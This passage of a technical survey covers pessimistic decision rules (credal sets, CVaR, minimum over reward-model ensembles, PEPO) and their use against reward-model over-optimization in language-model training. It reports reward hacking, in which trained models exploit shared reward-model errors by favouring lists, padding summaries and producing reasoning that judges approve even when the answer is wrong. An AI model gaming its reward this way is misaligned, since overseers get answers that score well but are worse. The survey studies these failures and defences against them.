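If a cell has had k visits and no crashes, the cut still leaves crash probabilities up to 1 − α^(1/k) in the credal set. With α = 0.15, this limit is 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. Once the true crash rate is well known, the set has little effect, and CVaR makes the agent reject the shortcut because the worst tenth of drives all end in a crash. A maximin agent without CVaR would eventually learn the rates and take the shortcut for its higher average.

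On a larger map, the direct route crossed twelve cells, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash. The second agent still took that route when the data contained 67 visits per cell, crossed the dangerous cells in 73% of runs at 90 visits, and became safe only at 167. The agent with the credal sets again never crashed.

Both maps favor the cautious agent because the cells with little data really were dangerous. If the three cells on the small map had been harmless, the agent would still have avoided them until the data included more than 50 harmless visits to each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot would miss a pot of gold for the same reason.

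Uncertainty about each cell also adds up along a safe route. Even after 1,000 crash-free visits to each ordinary cell, the worst-case chance of a crash somewhere on the detour is 4.6%. With only 100 visits to each, it would be 38%. In that case, if the data also included 20 crash-free visits to each hazardous cell, the worst-case chance for the shortcut would be 30%, and the shortcut would look safer than the detour even though it is actually more dangerous.

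### What the choice of α rests on

For a single unknown probability, a 1938 theorem by Samuel Wilks implies that, with enough data, the values kept at α = 0.15 include the true one about 95% of the time. This falls to about 55% at α = 0.75 and 25% at α = 0.95.

Researchers have used all three values. Antonucci and colleagues chose 0.75 by trial and error in 2011 and used 0.15 a year later. Löhr and colleagues used 0.15 for driving, but 0.95 for the hospital and for detecting unfamiliar images. A value of 0.95 suits detection, as the house-number example showed, but is harder to defend as a bound on the chance of sepsis, although it worked in the simulation.

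The theorem also assumes a well-behaved model with few parameters compared with the amount of data. The more parameters a model has, the lower α must be for the same confidence. To cover a full distribution over ten classes 95% of the time, α would have to be about 0.0002. The theorem doesn't provide a usable α for the weights of a large network.

In CreWare, the effect of α also depends on how quickly the method lets the weights fall with distance, because the weights are not real observations. If every weight doubled, the radius would halve, which is the same as replacing α with its square root, so an α of 0.15 would act like 0.39. Löhr and colleagues set the rate of decline from the typical distance between neighbouring training images, which is sensible but has no link to a confidence level. They leave open whether their sets can have formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction.

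The distances come from the trained network's embedding, so the method can detect that an input is unfamiliar only if the embedding preserves the difference. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a disease from the colour of the tissue and ignores its texture. An image with a familiar colour and a completely new texture would be embedded close to the training images, so the method would credit it with plenty of evidence and give it a narrow credal set. Löhr and colleagues name this dependence on the embedding as a limitation that needs closer study.

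## 2020 to 2026: pessimism over reward models in language-model training

A language model can choose among an enormous number of responses, whereas a hospital classifier chooses among a few actions. Researchers often train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response. If the reward model overrates even a tiny share of responses, training is likely to push the language model toward them. This makes pessimism about the reward attractive, but the uncertain reward functions are now networks with millions or billions of weights.

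### From comparisons to a training target

To train a reward model, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))),

where r is the reward. A response that scores one point more therefore wins 73% of the time. Training searches for the reward model that gives the recorded choices the highest probability, so it is maximum-likelihood estimation and normally keeps a single model.

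There are two common ways to use the result. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. In this section, β is the coefficient of the penalty on this divergence, not a person's rationality.

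Suppose one response in 1,000 gets a high score that it doesn't deserve. A batch of 512 responses then has a 0.40 probability of containing at least one of these. As the search gets more thorough, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true quality can start to fall. This is over-optimization, a form of reward hacking that researchers had noticed by 2020. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it systematically by using a large "gold" reward model as the true reward and training smaller proxy models on its judgements.

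The effect also appears when the true reward is whether an answer is correct. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer school maths problems and used a reward model to pick the best of n answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of varied reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

### Five reward models instead of one

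An ensemble of reward models is a rough credal set. If the learner allows every distribution over the members, the lower expectation of a response's reward is the lowest score any member gives that response. The set is rough because the ensemble contains whatever models the training runs happened to produce, as with ensembles of classifiers.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

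- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty

If one of five ensemble members overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2, so training can still reward the language model for exploiting that error. The minimum rises only if every member that would have given the lowest score overrates the response. A variance penalty lowers the score when members disagree.

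Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion weights and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some tests, they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among people. The five members of each ensemble shared data and a pretrained base, and differed only in the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the data.

The best-of-n experiments used proxy reward models with 44 million weights and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three rules gave a higher final gold reward than single models, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

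In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimization without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without notably lowering reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered reward a lot. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised their mean, but only about 20% when training penalised variance. Training on the mean evidently moved the language model towards responses on which the members disagreed.

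Taking the minimum separately for each response is more pessimistic than maximin over reward models. Suppose one model scores a policy's answers to two prompts at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 2. The policy averages 1 under either model, but the average of the minimums is 0. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work was also more pessimistic when it picked a new worst reward function at every step.

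Taking the minimum across reward models also requires their scores to be comparable. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change which response wins, so two reward models can fit the comparisons equally well and still differ by 5 on every response to that prompt. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring model, even though the gap doesn't reflect response quality. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

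### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. Models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on summaries and conversations with an assistant, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models that shared their pretraining were more likely to overrate the same responses than models that did not.

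On summarization, responses selected with a single large reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, as judged by an even larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them. Taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other rules, so these tests don't support using the most pessimistic rule by default.

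Even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately, they shared errors and gave higher rewards to the same faulty changes in output. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against such an ensemble, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

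No rule that uses only the ensemble members' scores can detect an error they all share. If every model overrates a response by 3, the response's mean and minimum scores both rise by 3 and the variance stays the same. Evaluation can also miss the error if the judge shares it. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used a judge that hadn't been exposed to the reward models' training comparisons. Coste and colleagues' tests may have missed similar errors because the gold model used for evaluation had also supplied the labels.

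Later work supports the more cautious conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve maths problems, using other models' judgements of its solutions as the reward. Using several judges smoothed the reward, but with long training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most judges approved even when the answer was wrong.

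*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging still helps. If a proxy reward is close to the true one on the starting model's responses, training on the proxy loses little true reward. Averaging reward models from different training runs brings the proxy closer by cancelling errors that vary between runs, but no amount of averaging removes errors that occur in every run.

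Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often a whole ensemble will fail, according to a recent result cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). For example, if three models each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two, all three might fail together a quarter of the time, or never.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but badly far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. Yu and colleagues penalize unfamiliar responses without relying on disagreement between ensemble members. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. Its predictions get worse on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward.

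They trained this predictor only on school maths. The table gives accuracy at n = 512 for three ways of choosing an answer.

| Problems | Highest reward | Highest reward minus penalty | Lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets. On the last two, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so the reward model was a poor guide there and the penalty reduced the damage from relying on it. The penalty would also lower the score of an unusually good answer.

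*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a broader form of pessimism, which limits how far the distribution of chosen responses can move from the starting model's. The method has theoretical guarantees, but Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it penalises unusual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly.

Pessimism can also be part of the reward model itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give cautious scores. A language model trained on those scores did better without a KL penalty than with one, even though it moved far from its starting point.

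### A worst case with a price

The mean and minimum of several reward models' scores can be far apart. If eight of ten models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2, the mean is 1.2 and the minimum is −2. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of scores that ranges from the mean to the minimum.

Let p be the learner's distribution over the response's reward, here with equal weight on each of the ten scores. An adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The response's effective reward is

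min over Q of [E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p)].

To find the minimum, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)], and let Q* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β)/Z. Q* gives more weight to low rewards. Writing out the two divergences shows that, for any Q,

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p) = β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The adversary's best choice is therefore Q*, and the effective reward is

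−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, changing p is too expensive and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst score and the formula gives the minimum. In between, it expands into a series that begins

mean − variance/(2β) + …

Stopping there gives Coste and colleagues' variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2β). The approximation is exact if the rewards are normally distributed. The table shows how accurate it is on the ten scores, which are far from normal.

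| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact effective reward | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.93 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | almost 1 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

(These variances divide by ten, as Coste and colleagues do. Hahami and colleagues divide by nine, which would give −0.22 and −4.49 in the last two rows.)

At β = 1 the approximation is too optimistic, because it ignores that the outliers are all low. At β = 0.25 it is lower than any of the ten scores, which no weighting of the models could justify. If all ten models scored a second response at −3, the variance penalty would be zero and that response would keep its score of −3. The approximation would then rank it above the first response, even though every model scores the first one higher. This can't happen with the exact formula, because raising every score always raises the effective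 reward.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles, because a single low score can strongly affect the exact formula. But with five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. They also suggest using the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty in training, which would remove the need to tune λ. In Coste and colleagues' runs with a KL penalty of 0.01, this would set λ to 50, whereas one of their reinforcement-learning tests used a λ of 0.1. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that the two values of β have different roles and need not be equal.

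The same framework can also reward uncertainty. One standard derivation of the training objective from Bayes' theorem gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is 1.78 for the ten scores at β = 1, above their mean. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't determine whether to add a penalty or a bonus, and the case for a penalty depends on the danger that training will exploit errors in the reward model.

The penalized worst case differs from BROIL's CVaR, which limits how much weight each reward function can gain and applies no penalty within that limit. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for rewards with heavy tails, where the exponential formula is unstable.

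### Rewards that fit the comparisons almost as well

The ensembles above keep every member. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply the likelihood cut to reward functions. Their learner has a fixed record of comparisons and can't ask for more. It keeps a reward function r if

log-likelihood of r ≥ highest log-likelihood − ζ.

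This corresponds to α = exp(−ζ). The learner then picks the policy that maximises

min over the kept r of [average reward of the policy − average reward of a reference policy].

The worst case needs a reference point, as it does in inverse reward design. Here the reason is that comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Zhan and colleagues recommend the policy that produced one side of the recorded comparisons as the reference.

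Their guarantee compares the learned policy with any target policy. If the class of candidates includes the true reward and people choose as the model assumes, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

target's true reward − learned policy's true reward ≤ √(c × C² × κ² × log(M/δ) / N).

N is the number of comparisons and c is a constant, so halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons. M measures how many meaningfully different reward functions the learner considers.

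The coefficient C is large when the data cover the target poorly, meaning that a reward function can predict the recorded comparisons well and still be badly wrong about how the target compares with the reference. Only the target needs good coverage. If the data contain little information about some other policy, the set probably contains a reward function under which that policy is bad, so the learner avoids it. If the target is the reference, C is zero, and the learned policy is at least as good as the reference.

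The factor κ reflects how little a choice reveals when one response is much better, because nearly everyone picks the better one whether the gap is 5 points or 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 5 if rewards range from 0 to 1 and about 150 if they range from 0 to 5. The wider range can therefore require about 870 times as many comparisons for the same bound.

Coverage is also hard to achieve when people judge whole sequences of actions. Even if each action is at most twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, a sequence of 10 actions can be 1,024 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of the individual steps isn't enough in general.

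The theory sets α to (δ/M) raised to a constant power. If that power were 1, a million candidate reward functions (M) and δ = 0.05 would give an α of 0.00000005, far below the values researchers use for classifiers. For a large network, M is vastly larger, so α would be even smaller.

Exact optimization takes a lot of computation because each candidate policy needs its own worst-case reward function, and finding it means searching all the networks that fit the comparisons well enough. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a two-level problem in which the parameters of the reward and the policy depend on each other. Zhan and colleagues call the exact problem computationally hard in general. Their practical version replaces the strict limit on likelihood with a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly, which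 makes training feasible but no longer solves the original problem exactly.

Best-of-n needs no search over policies, so it allows a simpler kind of pessimism. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) calculate a confidence interval for each response's reward and return the response with the highest lower limit. If one response has an estimated reward of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 1.6 ± 0.3, ordinary best-of-n returns the first and the pessimistic rule returns the second. The pessimistic rule's expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

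Their model also estimates how reliable different annotators are, and allows for some who tend to prefer the worse response. This affects the intervals, because careless choices give less information about the reward. But the reward must be a linear function of known features, usually taken from a pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that uncertainty sets calculated this way account for error from limited comparisons but not for errors in the pretrained features.

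### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the fact that any trained policy π implies a reward, which up to a constant for each prompt is

β × log [π(response) / starting model's probability of the response].

DPO can over-optimize too, because it treats this implied reward as if it were correct. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the minimum rule to it. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each part. It also makes each adapter's estimates slightly more conservative. To answer a prompt, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any member gives to each response and rescales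 these so that they add up to 1. (A correction for each prompt deals with the undetermined constant.)

Suppose two members give three possible responses these probabilities, and leave the correction aside:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| PEPO | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

PEPO favours B, on which the members agree. A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so PEPO can draw one from member 1 and accept it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by member 1's probability. It would accept A one time in six and B and C every time, so it would need two draws on average. It needs more draws when the members disagree more.

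Ensemble members trained on separate data should disagree where there are too few comparisons to settle the answer. Their disagreement reflects the evidence more closely than disagreement produced by different random seeds. But each member learns from less data, which is why Coste and colleagues trained every member on the full set.

Like Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, this one requires good coverage only of the policy one wants to match. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO also had this property, but they required knowing how the recorded responses were generated, which is often impossible when the responses come from several companies' models. However, Barla and colleagues' proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the size of the table. For 1,000 prompts with 100 possible responses each and δ = 0.05, it calls for 67 members, but their experiments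 used only a few.

The experiments tested PEPO on models with 7 to 34 billion weights. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off with two or three ensemble members. PEPO's highest win rate was 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. Adding more members eventually made the 7-billion-weight models worse.

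### Bad responses under a trusted reward

Another line of work applies CVaR to a language model's responses instead of to its possible rewards. Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) introduced risk-averse training, which uses one reward model and maximises the average reward of the worst fraction τ of responses to each prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that takes τ as an input, so a user can ask for more caution in medical advice than in casual conversation. It performed about as well as models trained separately for each level of τ. Feeding τ into the model's weights controlled the risk more reliably than describing it in the prompt.

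CVaR guards against chance in the language model's output but does not account for uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a language model always answers with a list, which eight of ten reward models score at 2 and two at −2. If training uses one of the eight, every response scores 2, so the CVaR is 2 at any τ, even though the minimum over the ten reward models is −2. Suppose another language model gives an answer in 95% of cases and an insult in the rest, and all ten reward models score the answer at 3 and the insult at −10. The average reward is 2.35 under every reward model, so using an ensemble adds no penalty beyond the insult's effect on the average, whereas the CVaR at τ = 0.05 is −10.

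Combining the two kinds of caution would require taking the worst case over both reward models and responses. Löhr and colleagues did something similar for classifiers, but risk-averse training uses a single reward model and assumes it is correct.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Extra training | Extra work per response |
|---|---|---|
| Five reward models on one base | Four more fine-tuning runs | Four more scores |
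| Five reward models with separate pretraining | Four more pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Four more scores |
| One reward model with three output layers | Two more small layers | Almost none |
| Penalty for unfamiliar responses | One small predictor | Two more passes, in parallel |
| Exact likelihood set | A search for the worst reward for each policy | None after training |
| PEPO | Two or three adapters, each on part of the data | Several members or repeated draws |
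| CVaR over responses | Several responses per prompt and a threshold network | None after training |

Reinforcement learning needs the ensemble's extra scoring only during training, while best-of-n needs it for every prompt. The best-of-n search can still take more compute than the ensemble. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on a high-end graphics card to generate and score 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts.

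An ensemble of five separate reward models, each with 1.3 billion weights, must keep 6.5 billion weights in memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared base of that size, which greatly reduced over-optimization compared with a single reward model. But members that share almost all their weights are likely to share errors. According to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. Averaging the weights of several reward models leaves only one model to run, but removes the disagreement needed for taking the minimum reward or penalizing variance.

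PEPO's adapters can train in parallel, each on a fraction of the data, so training can take less time than DPO, but generation is slower. Drawing repeated samples gave the best win rate but took the longest. A faster version, which combines the adapters one token at a time, gave the best balance of win rate and speed. PEPO doesn't produce a single set of weights, so it suits the last stage of training better than an intermediate one.

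Developers have taken part in this research. Eisenstein and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, experimented on research models. They released their 15 pretrained models so that others could build ensembles without repeating the pretraining.

Collecting new comparisons during training is another way to correct a reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated rounds of training in which the reward model learned from new judgements by a gold model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far training could improve the model.
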